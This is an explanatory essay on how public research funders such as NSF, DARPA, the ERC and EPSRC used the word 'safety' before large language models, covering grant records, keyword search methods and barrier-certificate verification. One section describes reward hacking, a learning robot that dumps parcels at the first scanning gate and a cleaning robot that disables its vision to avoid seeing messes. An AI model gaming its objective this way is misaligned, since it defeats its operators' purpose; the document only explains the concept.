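# How public research funders framed AI safety before large language models

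## What did "safety" mean to research funders before large language models?

Public research funders are government-financed bodies that pay universities, companies and laboratories to do research. They include the National Science Foundation (NSF) and, for defence, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the United States, the European Research Council (ERC) in the European Union, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) in Britain. They funded work on the safety of automated systems well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public became concerned about large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on vast amounts of it. The earlier work covered aircraft, cars, medical devices, robots and, increasingly, software that learns from data.

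Before large language models, public research funders used the word "safety" in at least four senses. The sense an agency had in mind affects how the research it funded relates to what researchers now call "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and the field that studies it. For example, an engineer who proved that a train's doors cannot open between stations may have been working on an early form of that problem or on a different one. Whether funders shifted money toward AI safety, and whether they did so before 2023 or only afterwards, also depends on what they meant by the word.

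### How a public grant comes about

Many grants begin with a call, or in American usage a solicitation, in which the funder publishes what it wants to pay for. Calls differ in how much they prescribe. NSF's *Chapter I*, the opening chapter of the agency's rules for applicants, separates programme descriptions from programme solicitations. Descriptions outline a broad area of interest, while solicitations are more focused, normally run for a limited period and put proposals in direct competition. A researcher answers with a proposal, which their employer, usually a university, formally submits.

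According to NSF's *Chapter III*, a programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at the agency, then reviews the proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The officer then recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. This can take up to six months, and the grants office, which alone can commit the money, generally needs another 30 days.

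NSF also publishes a short abstract for each award, which the programme officer may ask the researcher to help prepare. Under NSF's rules, the abstract is "an NSF document" that justifies the spending by explaining how the project serves the national interest. An abstract about safe autonomous vehicles is therefore a case for public money, possibly written jointly by an applicant and an official, rather than an account of what the project found. The call for proposals is a better guide to what the agency itself had in mind.

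### Who chooses the subject

Applicants to the ERC choose their own research topics. The ERC (2021), in its work programme for 2022, described its main grants as "bottom-up", without predetermined priorities and open to any field, with excellence as the only criterion. Panels of scientists and scholars judge the proposals. Changes in what the ERC funds therefore mostly reflect what researchers propose and what their peers rate highly, and these changes can be large. The ERC's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* counts 1,048 projects between 2007 and 2022 that developed, used or studied AI, about 7% of all ERC projects, with a total budget of about €2 billion. The share has been above 10% in every year since 2015 and came close to 15% in 2021. The count includes AI projects of every kind, in fields from ecology to law, so it does not measure safety research.

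NSF and EPSRC follow researchers' ideas too, but they also issue calls on themes they choose. The standard grant, the largest scheme listed in EPSRC's *Find the right funding for you*, has no closing dates. A panel ranks the proposals, and a senior manager sets the cutoff based on the money available that quarter. The April 2026 version of EPSRC's *How we allocate our research budget* also lists targeted calls that respond to government priorities, the council's own strategy or long-term problems in industry. The funder's staff choose the wording of targeted calls, including any use of the word "safety".

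DARPA is a mission agency, meaning it pays for research to obtain particular capabilities. It had a budget of about $3.5 billion in 2021 and has no laboratories of its own, so it works mainly through contracts with companies, universities and other institutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 programme managers, who generally stay three to five years, create the programmes and pick the projects. They can choose whether to consult peer reviewers, but they need the agency leadership's approval to support or end a project. Programme managers at NSF generally inherit existing programmes, must use review panels and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's 2009 web page for applicants, *Funding Opportunities*, likewise tied each announcement to one research programme.

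NASA, the US space agency, is another mission agency, and it also does research in its own centres. According to the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), NASA's Ames Research Center developed a data-driven method for spotting anomalies in 2003, because methods based on explicit models of the equipment had proved inadequate. NASA later used it to monitor the space shuttle and the International Space Station. An interagency task force wrote the plan for NITRD, the subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council that coordinates federal computing research. The plan presents the method, which gives warning before a part fails, under the safety and security of AI systems.

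### Four meanings of one word

A small robot that carries parcels along city pavements might use a camera and a learned recognition model to detect pedestrians, a controller to set its speed, and a learning program to improve its routes from experience.

To a safety engineer, the robot is safe if it does no harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in a harmful way, typically to protect human lives, the natural environment or assets. The engineer looks for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by the severity and likelihood of that harm. Suppose the robot waits for customers on the dropped kerb outside their building, and a wheelchair user has to go round it through traffic. The robot has created a hazard while working normally and delivering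 the parcel on time, so the engineer adds a requirement that it never stop on a dropped kerb. Khlaaf draws a similar distinction between system and safety requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car take the appropriate lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

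Computer scientists who prove things about programs use "safety" in a different sense. Leslie Lamport first formulated the idea in 1977, according to *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (2020). In his formulation, a safety property states that some bad thing will not happen, and a liveness property states that some good thing will. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later defined both exactly, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates their definitions. A property is a set of permitted runs of the system, where a run is an endless sequence of states. It is a safety property if every run outside the set begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into a permitted run, so a violation always happens at a definite moment. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a permitted run. Alpern and Schneider showed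 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

For the robot, "never move faster than one metre per second while a detected pedestrian is within two metres" is a safety property because it forbids a state. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is a liveness property. "Deliver it within 40 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is clear once 40 minutes have passed. The definition doesn't mention people, and in a computer network the bad thing may be just a request served out of order. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes a consequence of the definition: "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." For example, a robot that never leaves its depot because it has no battery meets the speed rule.

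In machine learning, the worry is often the recognition model, which may have learned from pictures taken on dry days and then encounter snow, or a child in a dinosaur costume crossing the pavement. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines safety as not causing harm and robustness as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions, and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A proof about the robot's controller cannot replace a robust camera system, because the speed rule covers only detected pedestrians. If the model misses the child, the controller stays within its rule and the robot hits the child at full speed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated this as distributional shift, where a system meets inputs very different from its training data, and they were particularly concerned about bad decisions that come silently.

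Alignment concerns the goal. Suppose the designers reward the learning program for every parcel that the scanner marks as delivered, and the program learns to drop parcels at the first gate that triggers a scan. The robot harms nobody, obeys the speed rule and has a camera that works in any weather, but it is not doing what anyone intended. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any. They distinguished reward hacking from negative side effects, which occur when the objective covers the task but leaves out the rest of the world. For example, the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Either fault would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data, because the objective is wrong.

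These meanings overlap, but a system can satisfy one without the other. The robot on the dropped kerb did what its owner wanted but endangered a stranger, while the robot at the gate defeated its owner's purpose but endangered nobody. Khlaaf argues from cases like the first that alignment is one kind of system requirement, because what people intend is a subjective need. A developer who treats alignment as safety can declare a system safe merely because it does what the developer meant it to do. By contrast, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper by philosophers, objects that a purely engineering view excludes conceptual work on the alignment problem.

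A single funding document can mix several kinds of safety problem. The 2016 NITRD plan attributed the difficulty of making AI systems safe to environments with too many possible states to test, behaviour that emerges from learning after deployment, goals that do not match what the programmers intended, and variation in how people respond to the machine. A search for the word "safety" cannot separate these problems, so someone has to read the passage.

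### Specification, verification, validation and assurance

Calls and abstracts on safe systems often use four terms from systems engineering. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, such as the robot's speed rule and its 40-minute limit.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof or exhaustive analysis where possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts the question informally as "did I build the system right?" NITRD referred to formal specifications, while the Singapore document also accepts qualitative justifications, which can fall well short of proof. Learned components are hard to verify by either standard, since nobody can specify exactly, in terms of pixels, what counts as a pedestrian.

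Validation checks whether the specification was the right one ("did I build the right system?"). For NITRD in 2016, this meant establishing that a system meets the user's operational needs, whereas in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* the needs may be those of the user, the developer or society. The wheelchair user in the road is not a user of the delivery robot, so the robot could pass validation under NITRD's definition but fail under the broader one. Machine-learning researchers also use "validation" for a different activity, checking a model on data held back from training, and it is not always clear from an abstract which meaning is intended.

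Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during use. It draws on everything above, so for the robot it might consist of a proof of the speed rule, camera tests in snow, a trial with residents of the street and a log of near misses. NITRD wanted assurance in place before an AI system went into widespread use, so that the system would operate "safely and securely, in a controlled manner".

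### Why the line falls at the end of 2022

The end of 2022 marks a change in public attention and in how many people used large language models, more than a change in technology. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, so the two years before ChatGPT were not strictly years before large language models. Khlaaf wrote in March 2023 that public adoption had peaked "in recent months" with the arrival of highly accessible tools, and named GPT-3 among the models then on commercial trial.

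One engineer's remark is weak evidence for a turning point, but the timing of grants also supports the date. NSF can take six months to review a proposal and another month to complete the paperwork, so researchers who received awards by December 2022 almost certainly wrote their proposals before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission adopted the ERC's 2022 rules in 2021. Awards made by December 2022 can therefore serve as a record of what funders and researchers thought before ChatGPT. Awards from early 2023 are harder to classify, because many will have come from proposals written in 2022.

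If GPT-3 were the boundary instead, awards from the second half of 2020 to the end of 2022 would move from before it to after it. This would have little effect on conclusions about ideas, since the 2016 plan and the older programmes would still come before the boundary. It would affect conclusions about money more, because the ERC's peak year for AI projects, 2021, would come after the boundary, and growth that was under way by 2013 could look like a response to language models. A claim that funding shifted is safer if it holds whether those two and a half years are counted as before or after.

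## What can a grant record show, and what does it leave out?

Many public funders list their awards in online databases, where anyone can look up what an agency paid for in 1995, who did the work and how the abstract described it. The databases are therefore the obvious place to trace a word like "safety" over several decades. But they leave out a lot, and some of the gaps can be mistaken for trends.

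### Four databases

NSF Award Search covers a single agency. A record normally gives the award's title, programme, start date and amount, the researchers and their institution, and the abstract. Rao, You and colleagues (2025), in *NSF-Scify*, downloaded the whole database, which held more than half a million awards from 1970 to September 2024. Their software could parse only 412,155 of them, so the analysis excluded more than 87,000. If older records are more likely to fail parsing, a count of the parsed records will exaggerate growth. Publication data are also incomplete. NSF has mostly linked publications to awards only since 2014, and only 18.4% of the materials science awards that Rao and colleagues examined had any.

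CORDIS, the European Commission's database, covers the EU's framework programmes, the multi-year research budgets that began in 1984. It includes ERC grants. Its records usually identify the call as well as the project's objective, partners and EU contribution, which makes it easier to compare a project's wording with what the funder asked for. Prosjektbanken, the database of the Research Council of Norway, starts in 2004. Some of its summaries are in Norwegian, in which "sikkerhet" means both safety and security, so a search for the word returns both senses. Gateway to Research belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, and mostly holds awards from the mid-2000s onwards. None of the four databases covers DARPA.

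Search results also depend on which part of the record is searched. UKRI's *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* records a University of Liverpool project on verifying programs that choose their own actions. The word "safety" is not in the abstract, but it appears in a later account of the project's impact, which mentions safety problems and the certification of unmanned aircraft. A search for "safety" limited to abstracts would therefore miss the project. The abstract has also lost some of the spaces between words, so a search for "formal verification" would miss "formalverification".

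### What researchers have done with the text

In *Identifying Information Technology Research Trends through Text Mining of NSF Awards*, Varlioglu, Said and colleagues (2025) analysed 50,780 award abstracts from NSF's computing directorate, covering 1985 to 2024. They wanted to know how research on information technology, which they associated with people's needs, differs from other computing research. They discarded records without an abstract, reduced words to their dictionary forms so that "users" counted as "user", and used programme names to sort the awards into 7,269 human-centred awards and 43,511 others.

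"Safety" is not among the 50 most frequent words in either group, although "control" is in both lists and "security" is in one. Some of the most frequent word pairs, such as "statutory mission" and "deemed worthy", come from a standard sentence that NSF attaches to its abstracts. Both pairs are more common than "machine learning". An analyst has to remove such sentences first, because if an agency introduces one partway through the period, the words in it will seem to become more popular.

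Sorting grants by programme name is quick but coarse. Varlioglu and colleagues excluded from the human-centred group any programmes on cyber-physical systems, in which software and a physical process act on each other. A project on stopping cars from hitting pedestrians would count as infrastructure research if one of these programmes funded it.

Funding calls contain information that award data leave out. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 funding notices that US federal agencies posted between 2009 and 2024, excluding defence and intelligence. They searched the full text for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and got 633 hits. They read these and kept the 407 that either funded AI directly or encouraged applicants to use it. Some of these mentions of AI were missing from both the notices' official summaries and the linked spending records,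 so a total based on spending records alone would be too low.

The notices also may not show how recipients will use the money. In 2023 the US housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and some housing officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants. The programme's rules did not forbid this, and the department learned of it only after the money had gone out. Somebody also has to read the search results, as another of Bateyko and Levy's examples shows. The US standards agency NIST offered money to state and local governments and their public safety organisations to map the insides of buildings with lasers, and expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely. A search for "safe" or "safety" would return this notice, which has nothing to do with the safety of automated systems.

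### How to search for safety

Bateyko and Levy's keyword search had a precision of 64%, meaning that 407 of the 633 notices it returned were judged relevant after a reading. Its recall, the share of all relevant notices that it returned, is unknown because measuring it would require checking the 39,881 notices without a keyword. If just one in a hundred of those concerned AI under another name, the search missed about half of the relevant notices. This is a real possibility for the early years, because the keywords came from government memos of 2024 and 2025 and did not include "robot", "autonomous" or "neural network".

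In a hypothetical example, a funder has made 1,000 awards, and a reader who went through them all would judge 50 to be about the safety of automated systems. A search of the abstracts for "safety" returns 80 awards, of which 30 are relevant and the rest concern food, drug trials and laboratory training. The search misses the other 20 relevant awards, most of which are for "dependable" control software or "high-confidence" medical devices.

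| Search terms (invented data) | Awards returned | Relevant awards returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 60% |
| the same, plus "dependable" and "high-confidence" | 105 | 45 | 43% | 90% |
| the same, plus "reliable" | 205 | 48 | 23% | 96% |

Adding the two specialist terms improves both numbers. Adding "reliable" finds three more relevant awards but also 97 irrelevant ones, because people apply the word to everything from batteries to survey data. Choosing the terms therefore comes first, and the best sources for them are funding calls and papers from the period, since today's vocabulary will miss projects that predate it.

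The analyst then reads a random sample of the awards the search returned, to estimate precision, and another of the awards it did not return, to estimate recall. The second sample has to be large. In the example, 920 awards lack the word "safety" and 20 of those are relevant. A sample of 100 would contain about two relevant awards on average, but roughly one time in ten it would contain none, and the analyst would conclude that the search had missed nothing. If the sample contained four, the analyst would estimate 37 missed awards and a recall of 45%, well below the true 60%. Sampling more heavily from programmes where missed awards are likely, such as control and robotics, helps if the analyst corrects for it afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists also worked from a sample of NSF awards, and any figure estimated from a sample needs a margin of error.

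The analyst then codes what "safety" refers to in each relevant award: harm, a formal property, robustness or alignment. Some awards will need more than one code. A second person should code part of the sample without seeing the analyst's codes, because frequent disagreement means the categories are too vague to support a count.

The analyst then compares each abstract with the solicitation and marks any that repeat a phrase from it. Leaving those awards out of a later count shows whether the trend holds without them.

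The last step is to weight the awards by money, which can change the result. Suppose the first search found 30 relevant awards worth £12 million in total and missed another 20. The missed awards are worth £18 million because one of them funds a large research centre. The search therefore found 60% of the awards but only 40% of the money. Conversely, if safety is only one of eight work packages in a large award, counting the full amount overstates spending on safety. The public record rarely contains the breakdown needed to do better than guess.

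### Echoes, promises and missing rejections

Applicants write for the people who will judge them. If a call asks for "trustworthy" systems, a researcher who has spent ten years proving programs correct has every reason to describe the next such project as trustworthy. The abstract is then good evidence of what the agency wanted, but much weaker evidence that the researcher's work changed. Grants without a set theme, such as the ERC's main grants and EPSRC's standard grants, offer a partial check. Their applicants have no themed call to copy, so a word that becomes more common there probably reflects a change among researchers or reviewers. A word that appears with a call and disappears when the call closes more likely came from the call's wording, although the money may also have drawn some people into new work.

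Abstracts also describe work that has not happened yet. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract two kinds of statement from NSF abstracts: claims, which the abstract presents as true, and proposals for what the project will investigate. In materials science they found an average of seven claims and nine proposals per award. When they prompted the model for claims alone, its output often included proposals, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two as well. Most of the claims are not results of the project either. In a sample of 810 claims from across the sciences, the largest groups were about what a technology or method can do (32.8%) and problems or gaps in knowledge (21%).

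Rejected proposals are a bigger gap, because funders usually keep them confidential. Suppose a funder made 10 safety awards one year and 20 the next. It may have received 100 safety proposals in the first year and 200 in the second, and funded 10% of them both times. Or it may have received 100 in both years, and funded 10% of them in the first and 20% in the second. The public record would be the same in both cases, so award counts alone cannot show whether the funder became more willing to support AI safety or researchers simply submitted more proposals. Universities do keep copies of what their staff submit, however, and at least one team has persuaded two universities to share them.

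### Language models and the wording of proposals

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses proposals from two large research universities, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. These include rejected and pending proposals. The study also uses the abstracts of all public awards from the two agencies, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH. The proposals and awards all had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

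To detect text modified by language models, the researchers compared how often each word occurred in abstracts from 2021 and in versions of the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in any later batch of abstracts a model had probably modified. In all four datasets, this share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Use varied between abstracts, with one group clustered near zero and another around 10–15%. The rise remained when the researchers removed AI terms from the calculation, so growth in the number of projects about AI cannot alone explain it.

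Abstracts with more signs of language model use also resembled recently funded work more closely. Qian and colleagues ranked abstracts by their distance in meaning from what the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with heavy use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower than those with light use (the 25th percentile) among NSF awards, and about four points lower among NIH awards. The comparison was between grants held by the same researcher, so the pattern does not just reflect less original researchers using language models more. Heavier use was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher at NIH, and with no detectable difference at NSF. These are correlations, and researchers may use language models mainly for their safer, more incremental proposals.

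Language models had barely affected the wording by 2022, so comparisons that end that year are less of a concern. Comparisons between years before and after that point are much harder. The words that revealed the use of models were mostly evaluative and elaborative, and several terms from safety research are also used as praise. "Robust", "reliable" and "trustworthy" could all become more common because models use them often, with no change in the research. A narrower phrase such as "collision avoidance" is probably less affected. Proposals drafted with a model's help also tend to resemble earlier awards, so if an agency funded many safety projects in 2022, such proposals might drift toward safety in 2024.

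A fairly easy test for the first problem is to have a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 and count how many more times each safety term appears. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test on their measure of distance and found that rewriting hardly changed it, which suggests that the ideas themselves had moved closer together. That result doesn't apply to counts of single words, which are far more sensitive to style. For comparing grants from before and after 2023, hand-coding what each project would do is safer than counting terms.

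### Why NSF now writes "SI"

US agencies have since had to rename the subject. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond human abilities, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. "SI" on an NSF page therefore means what "AI" meant before. For example, *Super Intelligence*, NSF's web page on its AI research, dates the agency's investment in "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s and lists ChatGPT among "generative SI systems".

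Award abstracts from before 2023 should still contain the term "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the change in terminology applies to new documents, and that existing grants keep their wording unless an agency or a new law alters them.

Newer records will probably mix "AI" and "SI". NSF's page keeps programme titles such as "Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence" but uses "SI" in the descriptions. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, Giella found "AI" in the names of half of the 12 projects listed by the department's Office of Science. A search for "AI" alone could show a false decline from October 2026. Adding "SI" to the search brings in false hits, because the same letters also stand for silicon and the International System of Units.

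## How did control and embedded-systems programmes define safety?

An embedded system is a computer inside another machine, such as the one that runs a car's anti-lock brakes. Its controller is the rule that turns measurements into actions. US agencies published a series of calls for research on these systems between 2003 and 2022. Their wording shows what the agencies wanted to make safe, which hazards worried them and what evidence they would accept.

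### "Do no harm"

NSF and NASA jointly issued the solicitation *Highly Dependable Computing and Communication Systems Research (HDCCSR)* (NSF 03-557) in 2003. They wanted software that people could use with confidence, meaning "that the systems will behave as expected and will do no harm".

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A planetary rover that drives exactly as its programmers expected can still crush an instrument they forgot about. The agencies went into detail only on the first standard. They did not identify who might be harmed or how, and the methods they invited, such as fault-tolerant software and programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes, mostly protect against software faults. The agencies seem to have regarded harm mainly as a consequence of such faults.

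NASA offered a test bed at its Ames centre in California. It included a rover whose software NASA expected to use as the basis for a Mars mission within ten years. The agency was also considering air traffic control software and flight electronics for crewed spacecraft.

For evidence, NSF and NASA wanted researchers to find attributes that a developer can measure before a system goes into use, such as the complexity of the interfaces between its parts, and show that these predict how dependable the system turns out to be. The agencies hoped this would give software a scientific basis comparable to that of engineering fields built on physics. They had $1.6 million for 2003, enough for about five awards of up to $160,000 a year. Winners had to apply separately to NASA for money for the test-bed work, and most would need it to fully fund their later years.

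### High confidence across the government

Federal agencies coordinated related research under the heading High Confidence Software and Systems, which NITRD described in its supplement to the president's budget for fiscal 2009. Members included NSF, NASA, NIH, NIST, the National Security Agency and the defence department's research organisations. The Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulate aircraft and medical devices, also took part.

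Agencies focused on different hazards. The Air Force Research Laboratory worked on unmanned aircraft, where a security flaw can make flight dangerous. NIH was concerned with equipment such as monitors for newborn babies and computer-aided radiation treatment, and NASA with keeping aircraft apart in crowded airspace. The National Security Agency's projects were largely about cryptography. NITRD listed "safe" as one of nine qualities, along with others such as "robust" and "scalable", so a count of "high-confidence" projects would include many that have little to do with physical harm.

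Certification was more prominent here than in the 2003 call. The FDA wanted requirements and metrics for "certifiable assurance and safety", and the Air Force laboratory planned to add formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to its work on certifying flight systems. Regulators usually want an argument about the particular device, even when a buyer may accept a prediction that a program will seldom fail.

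### The cyber-physical systems calls

NSF opened a much larger programme in 2008 with *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, solicitation 08-611. NSF expected to spend about $30 million on 30 to 40 awards in the first competition, nearly 19 times the 2003 budget for dependable software. Only part of this funding was for safety research. NSF listed safety as one of seven qualities, including efficiency and usability, in which future systems should surpass existing ones.

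Computer scientists describe software in discrete steps, while engineers describe a moving vehicle with continuous mathematics. NSF argued in the call that the lack of a theory joining the two "makes it impossible to guarantee safety and performance by design". Designers therefore added wide margins or relied on testing, which was becoming impractical as systems grew. Certification already accounted for more than half the total cost of a system. NSF also reported that fear of "unpredictable side-effects" was stopping even small software updates. The phrase referred to the unforeseen results of changing code, not to the "negative side effects" of an incomplete objective that Amodei and colleagues later described.

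NSF kept the $30 million budget and almost all of this wording in the 2010 edition, solicitation 10-515. Most of the revisions were administrative. Phrases about safety that recur in award abstracts from 2009 and 2010 may therefore come from the solicitations.

By 2013 the emphasis had changed. In solicitation 13-502, NSF set the goal of systems on which people can depend "with high confidence" and added security and resiliency to the list of qualities. Its example of a hazard was the electricity grid, where minor events can escalate into regional blackouts even if no single component is dangerous. NSF also linked safety to autonomy, arguing that more autonomous systems demand greater assurance and that engineers could no longer design them as closed, isolated systems.

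The 2013 call was also more specific about evidence. NSF wanted "evidence-based certification" that would stay valid as a system changed, and it required any project longer than three years to experiment on an actual cyber-physical system. The budget was about $32 million, with awards of up to $7 million.

In its 2017 revision, NSF placed more emphasis on rapid, real-time verification of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so that some checking would happen while the machine was running. NSF's partners on its 2021 call included the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration and several parts of NIH.

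### How engineers prove that a machine stays safe

Funders asked for formal verification in their calls but did not prescribe a method. Control researchers often begin with a model of how the system's state changes over time, usually written ẋ = f(x, d), where x is the state and d stands for disturbances such as wind. They then choose a set of possible starting states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no trajectory from a starting state ever enters the unsafe set. This is a safety property in the computer science sense, a requirement that something bad never happens, where the bad event is entering the unsafe set.

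For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed. The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap is zero and the car is still moving. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes respond half a second late, it needs 50 metres, because it travels 10 metres before it starts to slow.

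| Speed | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | With a half-second delay | With the delay, at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 127.5 m |

The controller therefore has to avoid many more states than the collisions themselves. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from an obstacle, is 35 metres away after the delay, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. With the delay included, the forbidden region is every state in which the gap is smaller than v²/10 + v/2, where v is the speed.

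Checking this for a real machine is harder. In his thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, Prajna (2005) pointed out that simulation cannot prove a continuous system safe, because the system has infinitely many possible states and nobody can try them all. Another approach is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so engineers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, because the approximation may have added them.

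A barrier certificate avoids computing the reachable set. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed the method for this purpose in 2004. The certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B is positive at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it fall, whatever the disturbance. In symbols, (∂B/∂x) · f(x, d) < 0.

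A trajectory starts where B is zero or negative. For it to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero to a positive value along the trajectory, and the third condition prevents that.

The third condition has to be strict, as it is in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). Prajna and Jadbabaie's original theorem required only that B not rise where it is zero, which is slightly too weak. Suppose a point moves right along a line at one metre per second, starting at −1, and the unsafe region begins at +1. The function B = x³ is negative at the start, positive in the unsafe region and level at zero, so it passes the original test, but the point reaches the unsafe region after two seconds. Prajna and Jadbabaie's second version, in which B may not rise anywhere, is sound and makes it easier for a computer to search for B, but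 some safe systems will fail it.

The braking car passes this second version. If we ignore the delay, we can let B = v²/10 − s, where v is the speed and s is the gap. B is positive at a collision, because the gap is zero and the speed is positive, and it is zero or negative at any starting state with enough room to stop. Under full braking, v²/10 falls at a rate of v and −s rises at the same rate, so B stays constant. A car that starts with enough room to stop therefore always has enough.

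The half-second delay makes the car a hybrid system, one that switches between different kinds of motion, in this case from coasting to braking. Each mode gets its own function, and the switch must not raise the value from zero or below to above zero. For the coasting mode, v²/10 + v × (delay remaining) − s works. It stays constant while the car coasts and equals the braking function when the delay runs out. Prajna and Jadbabaie also extended the approach to systems whose motion depends on their past states, in *Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems*.

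Finding a suitable function is usually the difficult part. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial B by trying to write each condition as a sum of squares, which is never negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

Engineers can also use a certificate to supervise a controller that nobody has verified. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup, and uses certificates to identify the states from which the backup can keep the system safe. If the advanced controller could take the system out of those states before the next check, the backup takes over. Suppose the car checks every tenth of a second and its advanced controller could accelerate by 3 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the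 backup has to take over when the gap falls below about 43 metres, rather than 40, to allow for acceleration before the next check. The paper applies the method to a car that has to obey stop signs and to a water tank pump.

### How many projects named safety?

NSF's 2008 call also offered to fund an online "virtual organization" for the new research community. Its website, CPS-VO, lists 117 early projects by title and award number, and the award numbers date them to between 2009 and 2012. The list gives each project's poster and presenter, so it may omit awards whose holders did not present.

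Six project titles, about 5% of the total, contain "safety". One of the six, Francesco Borrelli's project on active safety control in cars, also has the only title containing "high confidence". The count covers titles only, regardless of capitals or hyphens, and includes each entry once even if several universities shared the project.

This count is a minimum because the rule leaves out a project on avoiding collisions between objects in low Earth orbit and another on detecting when people fall. "Robust" or "robustness" appears in six other titles. Still, the low number fits a programme in which safety was one aim among several. None of the three titles that mention learning also mentions safety.

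A project with "high confidence" in its title was not necessarily about safety. In 2003, the NSF made an award for "High Confidence Control of Electric Power Networks". The researchers planned to design markets and incentives that would keep the power supply robust and efficient. Their abstract, available on Neurotree, a website that reproduces researchers' grant records, mentions faults and uncertainty but not safety.

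### Known models, named hazards and accountable operators

A proof of this kind depends on its model of the car. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A proof that assumed stronger braking would still be mathematically correct, but it would not show that this car is safe. Engineers don't need the exact braking figure, however. If they know it always lies between 4 and 6, they can use v²/8 − s, where v is the car's speed and s is the gap ahead, and the proof covers the whole range. The car must then keep a longer gap than it needs on dry days.

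Prajna noted that when disturbances are random, worst-case analysis usually leads to the conclusion that the system is unsafe. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, from 2007, therefore also provides an upper bound on the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state. This relaxes the requirement to prove safety with certainty, but it still requires a model of the random disturbances.

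Later researchers changed how they find barrier certificates but kept the same definition of safety. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses neural networks as certificates, and *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) builds them from data when a full model is missing. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) still defines a system as safe if it never enters a given set of unsafe states.

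Somebody also has to name the hazard in advance. The braking proof covers only the obstacle ahead. If the car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind, the proof is still valid, because the modelled state did not include the lorry. In its 2013 call, NSF acknowledged this sort of problem by asking for research on interference between smart components, between whole systems, and between systems and people.

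The third assumption is an inference from the calls' reliance on certification, which requires somebody to present the evidence and answer for the machine. An aircraft, for example, has a manufacturer and a pilot, and a radiation machine has a manufacturer and a hospital. By 2013, NSF no longer assumed a single manufacturer and expected these systems to come from changing supply chains in which nobody strictly controlled all the interfaces.

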